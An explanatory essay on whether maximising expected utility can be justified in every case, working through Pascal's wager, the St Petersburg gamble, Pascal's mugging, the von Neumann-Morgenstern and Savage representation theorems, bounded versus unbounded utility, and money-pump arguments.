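# Can a decision procedure be proved to maximise expected utility in every case? The test of Pascal-style problems

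## Expected utility and the Pascal-style problems

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Economists often use it to describe or predict what people do, and in many real situations it predicts badly. The normative version is a theory of how an agent ought to choose, so people's failure to follow it does not by itself count against it.

The theory deals in prospects. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities; many authors call it a gamble or a lottery. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it to the alternatives. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility:

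EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + p₃ × u₃ + …

An agent who follows the theory picks the option with the highest total, or any of the leaders if several tie.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker who gives rain a probability of 0.6 must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10.

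| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. If the three outcomes keep their order but their utilities become 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

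Utility is also different from money. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to. An extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

### The standard and the procedure

"Maximise expected utility" can be a standard for judging a choice, however the agent arrived at it. It can also be a decision procedure, which takes a description of a choice and returns an option. The distinction is familiar from ethics. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used it to answer critics who rejected act-utilitarianism because it is hard to apply. He argued that this is no objection to an account of what makes acts right. Askell, in *Act utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gun with a misaligned sight. The standard is to hit the target, but the best procedure may be to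 aim two feet to the right of it.

The umbrella example shows the same gap. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p) when rain has probability p, so taking it is better exactly when p is above one half. A walker who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not will therefore meet the standard every time, even if they have never heard of utility. With the altered utilities, the threshold is two thirds, so at p = 0.6 the same habit picks the worse option. Anyone proving that a procedure meets the standard therefore has to specify the range of choices the proof covers.

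A proof that covers every case could establish quite different things. It might show that every option has an expected utility. This is trivial when there are finitely many outcomes with finite utilities, but with infinitely many outcomes the sum can grow without limit or never settle on a value. Or the proof might show that some procedure always finds the option with the highest expected utility. That can fail even when every option has an expected utility. For example, if an agent may name any whole number and receive that much utility, no option has the highest expected utility. Careful statements of the rule therefore include the proviso that one should maximise expected utility when there is a maximum.

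The remaining aim is to show that it is rational to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Some philosophers think this needs no argument. Others derive it from axioms on preference, or argue that the policy gives better results in the long run. Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the others. Even if a computer always found the maximum, it would still be an open question whether anyone should act on its answer, and a proof that one ought to maximise would not provide a method for doing so.

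### Dominance and stochastic dominance

Some options can be compared without expected utilities. Dominance is the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state of positive probability. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives an example. A magician will toss a coin of unknown bias and pay $1 for a correct guess, and a bystander will pay an additional $1 to anyone who bets on heads.

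| | Heads comes up | Tails comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Choose heads | $2 | $1 |
| Choose tails | $0 | $1 |

Betting on heads does better than the alternative if the coin lands heads and equally well if it lands tails. As long as heads has some chance, betting on it has higher expected utility, and the bettor need not know how large that chance is. This reasoning assumes that the bet does not influence the coin. Decision theorists disagree about whether expected utility and dominance give the same advice when the choice is evidence about the state of the world, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor stocks a box according to a forecast of what the agent will do.

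Stochastic dominance drops the state-by-state comparison and looks only at chances. An option is better, on this principle, if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Take a fair coin and two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 2 | Chance of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
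| Gamble B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Plain dominance does not rank A and B, because B does better on tails. But A is as likely as B to yield at least 1 and at least 2, and more likely to yield at least 3, so A stochastically dominates B.

Expected utility never conflicts with either principle when the sums are finite, but problems arise when they are not. If one option is at least as good as another in every state and better in one, each term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term for the other option, and one term is larger. The last three columns of the table illustrate stochastic dominance. When payoffs are whole numbers from zero upwards, the chances of reaching each level add up to the expected utility, which is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. An option with better chances at every level therefore has a higher expected utility.

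### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal set out his wager in the *Pensées*, his unfinished collection of notes. He wanted to show, without proving that God exists, that one ought to believe in God or at least take steps towards belief. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

Pascal opens with what amounts to a dominance argument. If God exists, the believer gains everything; if not, the believer loses nothing. He then has an imagined opponent reply that one may perhaps wager too much. A religious life has costs, and if God does not exist the believer has paid them for no return, so dominance no longer applies. Pascal needs probabilities, and he brings in an infinite prize. In the modern statement f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers, whatever they may be:

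| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The calculation uses the conventions that infinity plus any finite number is infinity and that infinity times any positive number is infinity. The expected utility of wagering for God is then ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞. The expected utility of wagering against is f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite, so one should wager for God.

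The recommendation is the same whether the probability of God's existence is one in two or one in a trillion, provided it is above zero. The same arithmetic also fails to distinguish a way of life that offers a 99% chance of salvation from one that offers a one-in-a-billion chance. If the two are alike in every other respect, both have an expected utility of ∞, although the first stochastically dominates the second.

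Some critics of the table object that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands. Others, such as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, have doubted whether infinite utility makes sense. Anyone who shares Jeffrey's doubt can refuse the wager at the first step.

### The St Petersburg gamble

That refusal does not dispose of the St Petersburg gamble, in which every prize is finite. A fair coin is flipped until it first lands heads, and if this happens on flip n the player wins 2ⁿ. The first five terms of the expectation are:

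| First heads on flip | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 |

Each further flip halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every term is 1. The first n terms add up to n, so the full series has no finite total. The rule therefore implies that a player should give up any finite amount for one game, even though the chance of winning no more than 4 is three quarters.

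The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a 1713 letter from Nicolaus Bernoulli, whose game used a die. Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728. Cramér, and then Daniel Bernoulli in a 1738 paper in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, answered that money has diminishing utility. This works when the payoffs are in money, so the modern version pays 2ⁿ units of utility, in whatever goods will provide them, and the expected utility is again infinite.

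Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the bet is a liar, because no bank is indefinitely large and so nobody could honour it. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that an agent who assigns any positive probability to the offer being genuine still faces an infinite expectation, because a positive number times infinity is infinity.

The game is peculiar even if it stops after forty flips and pays nothing when heads has not appeared. The expectation is then 40, and the top prize is 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion. Half of the expectation comes from flips 21 to 40, so an agent who pays 39 to play is paying mostly for those prizes, even though it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of winning any of them.

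### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

The number is written in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow means repeating the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows repeat exponentiation, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A tower of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and writing out 3^^^3 would take far more material than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, has four arrows. It is the last number in a list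 of 3^^^3 numbers that starts with 3, where each later number is a tower of threes as tall as the previous number was large.

Yudkowsky picked such a number because it is enormous but quick to state. He was considering Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that sets a hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before considering the evidence at hand) by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the probability. Magic powers from outside the Matrix require a long program, so Yudkowsky grants that the threat is far less probable than its few English words suggest. But a few more symbols can raise the stake from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 while barely lowering the probability further. He imagines a fraction written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has letters, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives, for practical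 purposes, 3^^^^3.

One reader of the post objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. This answer doesn't have to be very convincing, because unless the two probabilities match almost exactly, the difference between them is multiplied by 3^^^^3 and outweighs everything else in the calculation. Yudkowsky was concerned that an AI would act on the result, whereas a person would laugh it off. He said that he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and that he had no satisfactory resolution.

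Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of an honest mugger at one in a thousand. When the mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal has a good reply: he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres, so the bigger promise is less credible. The mugger then claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the man both has such powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The rest is arithmetic:

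- The wallet is worth one happy day, which Bostrom calls 1 util.
- A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days has an expected value of 1 util, so the deal would be exactly fair.
- The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) days. The expected gain is 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 utils.
- After subtracting the wallet, Pascal is 99 utils ahead in expectation.

Pascal tries to avoid handing over his wallet by raising his doubts about infinite values. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal gives him the wallet.

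Baumann (2009), replying in the same issue of the journal, argued that the trick lies in the order of events, because Pascal commits himself to a probability before he hears how much is promised, and the mugger can then name whatever sum makes the deal attractive. This is a fair criticism of the dialogue, but to be safe from the mugger, Pascal's probability has to fall at least as fast as the promised payment rises. His remark about the 20,000 livres gives him no reason to think that it falls so fast when the payment is in magic. The mugger does not need magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), Balfour has him appeal to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

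Infinity enters these problems in different places, or not at all:

| | An outcome of infinite value | Infinitely many outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's wager | Yes | No | ∞, given the conventions above |
| St Petersburg gamble | No | Yes | No finite sum |
| Pascal's mugging, in Bostrom's numbers | No | No | 99 |

The last row is the awkward one for a defender of the rule. Pascal's expected utility exists, and simple multiplication shows which option has the higher expected utility. One can dispute only whether he would be rational to take that option, or whether he should have supplied different numbers.

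### Why long shots are the test

Everyday choices do little to decide between expected utility and its competitors, because the competitors usually agree with it. One competitor ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million and otherwise maximises expected utility. The walker takes the umbrella under both rules. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, gives another ordinary case, a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. If utility is money, the bet is worth $3 − $2 = $1 and is acceptable under both rules. The two rules differ on long shots. In Bostrom's deal, expected utility comes to 99, while the threshold rule counts only the lost wallet, at −1. The St Petersburg gamble has no finite value under expected utility, but it is worth 19 under the threshold rule, applied flip by flip, because the twentieth flip is the first with a probability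 below one in a million.

Some competing decision rules are designed to agree with expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a rule by Mark Colyvan that compares two options by summing the differences between them state by state. When the number of states is finite, it always gives the same ranking as expected utility. It can also rank some pairs of options whose individual expected utilities are infinite or undefined.

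Experience cannot settle the matter either. Someone who accepted a fresh offer like Bostrom's every second, each with an independent chance of one in 10 quadrillion, would wait on average about 300 million years for a payout. Within a human lifetime, an agent who always pays will almost certainly end up poorer than one who always refuses. Expected utility theory predicts this, so the losses do not refute it.

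Nearly everyone's intuition is that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is much less clear what that intuition is based on. People may be right to sense that his probability was too high, or that 10^18 happy days are not 10^18 times as good as one. The rule of maximising expected utility may itself be wrong about tiny chances. Yudkowsky also took seriously the possibility that the intuition is mistaken because people cannot feel the difference between a large number and an unimaginable one. Someone who believes this can accept the arithmetic and pay the mugger.

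## What the representation theorems prove

The best-known argument for maximising expected utility derives utilities from preferences. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's ranking of prospects with known probabilities meets four conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected number. Philosophers call such results representation theorems. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* counts those of Frank Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage among the most influential.

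### The four axioms

In what follows, a mixture of A and C is a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
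- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, for instance, also prefers a coin flip for tea or nothing to a coin flip for coffee or nothing.

The theorem concerns prospects with finitely many outcomes. An agent's preferences over them satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks prospect A at least as high as prospect B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for A as for B. One can choose the zero and unit of u freely, as with a temperature scale, but u is otherwise unique.

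### The proof by calibration

An agent might prefer a day at the coast to a day at home, and a day at home to a day on a broken-down train. We can assign the coast a utility of 1 and the train a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between the coast and the train is exactly as good as the day at home. If that gamble has a 0.6 chance of the coast, the day at home has a utility of 0.6.

Independence guarantees that there is only one such number, because it makes a higher chance of the coast always better. Suppose one gamble gives a 0.7 chance of the coast, another gives a 0.6 chance, and both otherwise yield the train. They share a 0.6 chance of the coast and a 0.3 chance of the train. In the remaining 0.1, the first yields the coast and the second yields the train, so the agent's preference between the coast and the train determines how the gambles rank.

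Now let the agent compare two prospects that involve all three outcomes:

| | Coast | Home | Train | Equivalent chance of the coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62 |
| Prospect B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58 |

By independence, the agent can replace the day at home with its equivalent gamble without making either prospect better or worse. Each prospect then reduces to a gamble between the coast and the train, with a 0.62 chance of the coast in A and a 0.58 chance in B, so by transitivity A is better. The expected utility of A is also 0.62, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.62. The same replacement works for any finite number of outcomes, and the equivalent chance of the best outcome always equals the prospect's expected utility.

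Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof makes the easily missed assumption that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is the same prospect as a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities. Their agent is therefore indifferent to the number of stages in a gamble.

The scale can also extend beyond the outcomes that fixed it. If a day at the coast is exactly as good as a 1% chance of a year of travel and a 99% chance of the train, then the year of travel has a utility of 100. If the day at the coast is exactly as good as a one-in-a-trillion chance of some other outcome, with the train otherwise, then that outcome has a utility of a trillion. The four axioms allow utility to increase in this way without bound, as long as each prospect has finitely many outcomes.

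### What the theorem leaves open

The agent in the example had to know how a day at home compares with various gambles before anyone could assign that day a utility. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a method of choosing. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* accordingly treats expected utility as a standard rather than a decision procedure.

The theorem also doesn't determine which utilities to have. An agent who sets the utility of the day at home at 0.7 gets 0.64 for A and 0.66 for B, and should choose B. Both agents satisfy the axioms. In Bostrom's version of the mugging, the step from 10^18 happy days to 10^18 utils is also an extra assumption. Suppose that for Pascal no number of happy days is worth more than 10^15 utils. At his odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best possible offer is then worth 0.1 utils, which is less than the wallet, so Pascal can keep his wallet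 and still satisfy all four axioms.

The theorem does constrain him if he has certain other preferences. Suppose that, for any number of extra happy days, he is indifferent between getting them for certain and a coin flip between twice as many and none. One day is then as good as a 1/2 chance of two days, which by independence is as good as a 1/4 chance of four, and so on. After 54 doublings, one day is as good as about a 1-in-18-quadrillion chance of 18 quadrillion days. The mugger offers better odds than that and far more days, so Pascal must pay. This follows even though his initial preferences concerned only coin flips and none of the axioms is specifically about tiny probabilities.

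### From description to duty

Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that even if one ought to have such preferences, it does not follow that one ought to maximise expected utility. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is not one.

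They illustrate the gap with Jones, who has a glass of aged whisky. Given what he believes and wants, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. As long as his preferences as a whole match those of some puritanical maximiser, he satisfies every axiom, and the theorem assigns him the puritan's utilities. In another case, a blow to the head leaves Sherlock Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs and values but his own old preferences. He now values putting Irene Adler in danger but still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, although they no longer describe what he values.

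The argument would succeed if the probabilities and utilities that the theorem constructs were always the ones the agent has. Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, call this assumption Representation Accuracy. They argue that it has no support as a psychological claim, because it concerns agents who satisfy all the axioms and actual people do not. Defining "utility" as whatever the theorem constructs would make the assumption true. But then anyone who satisfies the axioms maximises utility automatically, and anyone who violates them has no utilities to maximise, so the duty to maximise guides no one.

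Lyle Zynda raised a related problem about the probabilities. As Elliott explains in a draft, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, any preferences that fit expected utility with probabilistic beliefs also fit some other rule with beliefs that are not probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that produces such beliefs, f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2. It turns a probability of 0 into −1, a half into 0, and 0.9 into 8. Suppose an agent has confidence c in an event on this scale and weights the event's utility by 1 − 1/(c + 2). That weight equals the original probability, so the agent makes exactly the same choices as an ordinary maximiser, and preferences alone cannot reveal which of the two someone is.

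Zynda thinks the two descriptions are notational variants of a single state of mind. A serious drawback of this view is that any rescaling that keeps events in the same order would describe that state equally well. There would then be a fact about whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not about how much more likely.

A defender of the theorem can reply that agents only have a duty to choose as if they were maximising expected utility, whatever goes on in their heads. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply defeats the argument's purpose, because choosing that way is just satisfying the axioms, which the argument assumed from the start. They are right that the theorem adds no new obligation. But it does show what the axioms jointly commit an agent to, which can be surprising, as with Pascal's 54 doublings. Anyone who rejects what expected utility recommends about a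 finite prospect, given the utilities that calibration assigns, must also reject an axiom.

Showing that an agent has to accept the axioms takes a separate argument, such as a money pump, in which a series of trades leaves someone who violates them worse off for certain. The rule can also be defended without representation theorems. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes probabilities and utilities as given and justifies a version of the rule from dominance. Meacham and Weisberg favour treating the rule like a principle in ethics and weighing it against considered judgements about cases.

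### Infinitely good outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot support Pascal's wager, because its continuity axiom excludes an infinite prize. If salvation is better than a good earthly life, and that life is better than a slightly worse one, continuity requires some gamble between salvation and the worse life to be exactly as good as the good life. But if salvation has infinite utility, any positive chance of it makes the gamble better than the good life, while a zero chance leaves only the worse life, so no probability makes the two equally good.

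The conventions for calculating with infinity also violate independence. The good life is better than the worse one, but an even chance of salvation or the good life has the same expected utility, ∞, as an even chance of salvation or the worse life, so neither gamble is preferred.

An agent can avoid the second problem by ranking options by their chance of salvation and using earthly goods only to break ties. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and it places a 99% chance of salvation above a one-in-a-billion chance. But it violates continuity, and no single real-valued utility function can represent it. *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"* works out what remains of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory without continuity.

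Continuity implies that for any finite prize, however large, some chance of it is too small to be worth five dollars. But this does not protect the agent from a mugger who names the prize after hearing the agent's probability.

### Infinitely many outcomes

The theorem also doesn't cover the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinitely many outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that an agent can maximise expected utility over finite prospects without doing so over infinite ones. Independence and continuity constrain mixtures of a few prospects at a time, and a finite number of mixtures cannot build an infinite prospect out of its outcomes. The axioms therefore don't require its value to depend on theirs. An agent could be indifferent between all outcomes, and so between all finite prospects, and still prefer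 some infinite prospect to every one of them without violating any of the four axioms.

The construction uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that such a ranking exists without providing a way to write it down. A single agent that satisfies the four axioms but fails to maximise expected utility is enough to show that no proof from those axioms alone can cover every case, though a commenter on the post doubted that such agents matter in the real world. The post suggests adding maximisation over infinite prospects as a further hypothesis about rationality, and notes that utility would then have to be bounded. With unbounded utility, one could build a St Petersburg gamble out of the outcomes, and its expected utility would have no finite value to maximise.

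### Savage's theorem

Savage reached a similar conclusion from axioms alone, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as known, whereas Savage derives them from preferences along with the utilities. An option, in his framework, is an act, which assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, give his first six axioms in symbols. In words they come to this:

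| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | Preference is complete and transitive. |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same consequence on some event, changing that shared consequence does not change their ranking. |
| P3 | Swapping a consequence for a better one improves an act, unless the agent gives no weight to the event on which it occurs. |
| P4 | Which of two events an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
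| P5 | The agent prefers some consequence to some other. |
| P6 | If f is better than g, then for any consequence one can divide the states into finitely many events so minor that substituting the consequence on any one of them, in either act, leaves f better. |

The sure-thing principle plays the same role as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Suppose two bets pay different amounts if it rains or stays dry, but both pay 10 if it snows. If the snow payment rises to 100 in both, an agent who preferred the first bet should still prefer it.

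P4 lets us infer probability comparisons from preferences between bets. An agent who would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow counts rain as more likely. To turn these comparisons into numbers, Savage needs events that can be divided as finely as one likes, which P6 guarantees. P6 also excludes infinitely good consequences, for much the same reason as continuity does. If g were changed to offer salvation on any event to which the agent gives positive probability, g would become the better act, however small that probability.

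If preferences satisfy P1 to P6, their ranking of acts with finitely many consequences matches expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. P6 rules out a world with finitely many states. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove the result from weaker conditions, which also allow some finite cases, such as a world with a fixed number of equally likely states.

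### Why Savage's utilities are bounded

Savage added a seventh axiom solely for acts with infinitely many consequences. P7 requires that if act f is at least as good as every consequence that act g could produce, then f is at least as good as g. Likewise, if f is no better than each of g's consequences, then f is no better than g. Both conditions apply given any particular event as well as overall. The axiom seems plausible at first, because it would be odd for someone who would not trade f for any of g's consequences to trade f for g.

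Savage did not know at first that his axioms limit utility. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proved that they do, and a version of his argument needs only the St Petersburg gamble. Suppose that utility has no upper limit and, for simplicity, that there are consequences worth exactly 2, 4, 8 and so on.

1. P6 provides events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let f be the act that pays 2 on the first event, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on without end.
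2. This act is better than any of its own prizes. Take the prize worth 1,024, and compare it with a cut-down version of f that pays only 2 on every event after the 1,024th. The cut-down act has finitely many consequences and an expected utility just above 1,024, so it is better than the prize. By P7, applied to the later events, f is at least as good as the cut-down act. The same reasoning works for every other prize.
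3. Let g be the same as f except that it pays 4 on the first event instead of 2. By P3, g is better than f.
4. Every prize that g could pay is also a prize of f. By step 2, f is better than each of them, so by P7 f is at least as good as g. This contradicts step 3.

The same argument with ever larger losses shows that utility must also have a lower bound. Dropping P7 removes the contradiction, but P1 to P6 alone do not tie the value of an act with infinitely many possible outcomes to its consequences. Other authors derive similar conflicts from versions of independence or dominance that apply to infinitely many outcomes at once. Anyone who accepts all of Savage's axioms must accept that utility is bounded, but whether any particular bound is believable is a separate question.

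### Keeping utility unbounded

The argument also needs f to be one of the acts that the agent ranks. Savage's framework includes it automatically, because any assignment of consequences to suitable events counts as an act. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, observes that the classical theories all exclude gambles with unbounded payoffs, in one of two ways. Savage limits how good an outcome can be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allow ever better outcomes but no single gamble that ranges over all of them, and Goodsell groups Richard Jeffrey with them. He thinks both strategies have drawbacks serious enough to make the complications of unbounded utility look more palatable.

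The restriction on gambles can be much milder than a ban on those with infinitely many outcomes. A gamble that pays n units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer n, has no upper limit on its payoffs, but its expected utility is 2. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms for preferences over a set of gambles that may include such cases. The axioms hold exactly when some utility function represents the preferences and gives every gamble in the set a finite expectation, and the function need not be bounded. The set must contain every mixture of any two of its members, but it need not contain the St Petersburg gamble.

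Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, similarly extends the theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. He uses a condition called truncation-continuity, which means roughly that if one act is better than another, it remains better when its prizes are capped at a high enough level. His version covers normal distributions (bell curves), which have no largest or smallest value but do have a finite average. It doesn't cover the St Petersburg gamble in units of utility, which has no finite average.

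These theorems exclude more than the St Petersburg gamble itself. They also exclude any ordinary option that the agent thinks has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to such a gamble, because that chance alone makes the option's expected utility infinite. The theorems cover an ordinary option only if the agent is certain that it won't lead to one.

Another approach keeps the acts and weakens the ordering. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) allows unbounded utility in a theory modelled on Savage's by dropping completeness, the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of decisions. An agent who cannot rank two options cannot follow the advice to choose the better one.

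In *Utility need not be bounded*, a LessWrong post, Richard Kennaway proposes a revision of Savage's axioms that allows unbounded utility. He compares the problem with integration, the calculation of the area under a curve. Some functions, such as the sine function over the whole line, have no integral, and mathematicians accept this without concluding that numbers must have an upper limit. Similarly, Kennaway's axioms admit the St Petersburg gamble with infinite utility, as a "second-class citizen", but exclude wilder games, such as a St Petersburg gamble in which every other prize becomes a loss. By his account, every preference ranking that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies his, with the same probabilities and utilities, so anyone who can accept the weaker axioms has less reason to infer a bound from Savage's. Some details of the proofs were missing when he announced the system,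 and he later reported that he had filled them in. Comparing expectations still does not show whether to choose the St Petersburg gamble or the version with a better first prize, because both have infinite expected utility.

A commenter objected that Kennaway had made the problem easier by excluding the hard cases. Some people, the commenter included, give a positive probability to being offered one of the excluded games and have preferences about what to do if that happens. Kennaway replied that one can always object "yes, but what if?", and that he puts such games outside the scope of utility theory. He added that Savage's axioms exclude even more than his do. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers Savage's system, but in giving it he concedes that neither set of axioms covers every preference a person might have.

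## Money pumps, long-run averages and stochastic dominance as defences of the rule

Philosophers use money pumps to persuade people who do not already accept the axioms. The prospect of a sure loss gives these people a reason to adopt an axiom even if they never found it plausible.

### A pump against cyclic preferences

Suppose a traveller prefers an Athens ticket to a Berlin ticket, a Berlin ticket to a Cairo ticket, and a Cairo ticket to an Athens ticket. These preferences violate transitivity. Starting with the Athens ticket, she will pay $1 to swap it for Cairo, $1 to swap Cairo for Berlin, and $1 to swap Berlin for Athens. She then has her original ticket and $3 less.

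The money pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows that all three offers are coming, she will see that accepting Berlin leads to Athens and a total loss of $3. She prefers Cairo and a loss of $1 to that, so she stops at Cairo.

A different set of offers catches her even if she looks ahead. Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest defence of the approach, favours pumps in which the agent pays at the start. A trader makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the traveller accepts one:

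1. Pay $1 to keep the Athens ticket and end the dealing.
2. Swap Athens for Berlin.
3. Swap Athens for Cairo.

She knows that she would accept Cairo at the end. So when the trader offers Berlin, she is choosing between Berlin and Cairo, and she would take Berlin. The opening offer is therefore a choice between Athens less $1 and Berlin. She pays the dollar to keep Athens, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

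The argument assumes that accepting a certain loss is irrational, that $1 is too little to reverse any of her preferences, and that she knows which offers are coming. It also assumes that she can predict her later choices from her present preferences. This last assumption is demanding, because she would hear the Cairo offer only after refusing two offers that, by her own reasoning, she should have accepted, and she might make another mistake.

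### A pump against violating independence

Independence matters more for long shots, because some ways of refusing them violate it. One is the threshold rule, which ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in a million. Suppose someone who follows this rule has a free ticket for a two-stage draw. They have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the second stage, and otherwise they get nothing. At the second stage they can choose 1,000 utils for certain or a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 million utils.

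| | Value at the second stage | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prize | 1,000 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 |
| Long shot | 0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 | 0, because the overall chance is 1 in 10 million |

The agent prefers the safe prize before the draw but the long shot at the second stage. This violates independence, because the draw only mixes each option with the same 999 in 1,000 chance of nothing.

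Before the draw, the organiser offers to remove the long shot from the second stage for 0.5 utils. The agent knows that they would otherwise choose the long shot, which they currently regard as worthless. Paying is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to them and not paying is worth 0, so they pay. But they could have declined the offer and chosen the safe prize at the second stage, which would have left them 0.5 utils better off however the draw turned out.

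### The resolute agent

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational agent can be resolute. Such an agent plans before the draw to take the safe prize and carries out the plan at the second stage, even though they would then prefer the long shot, so they pay the organiser nothing.

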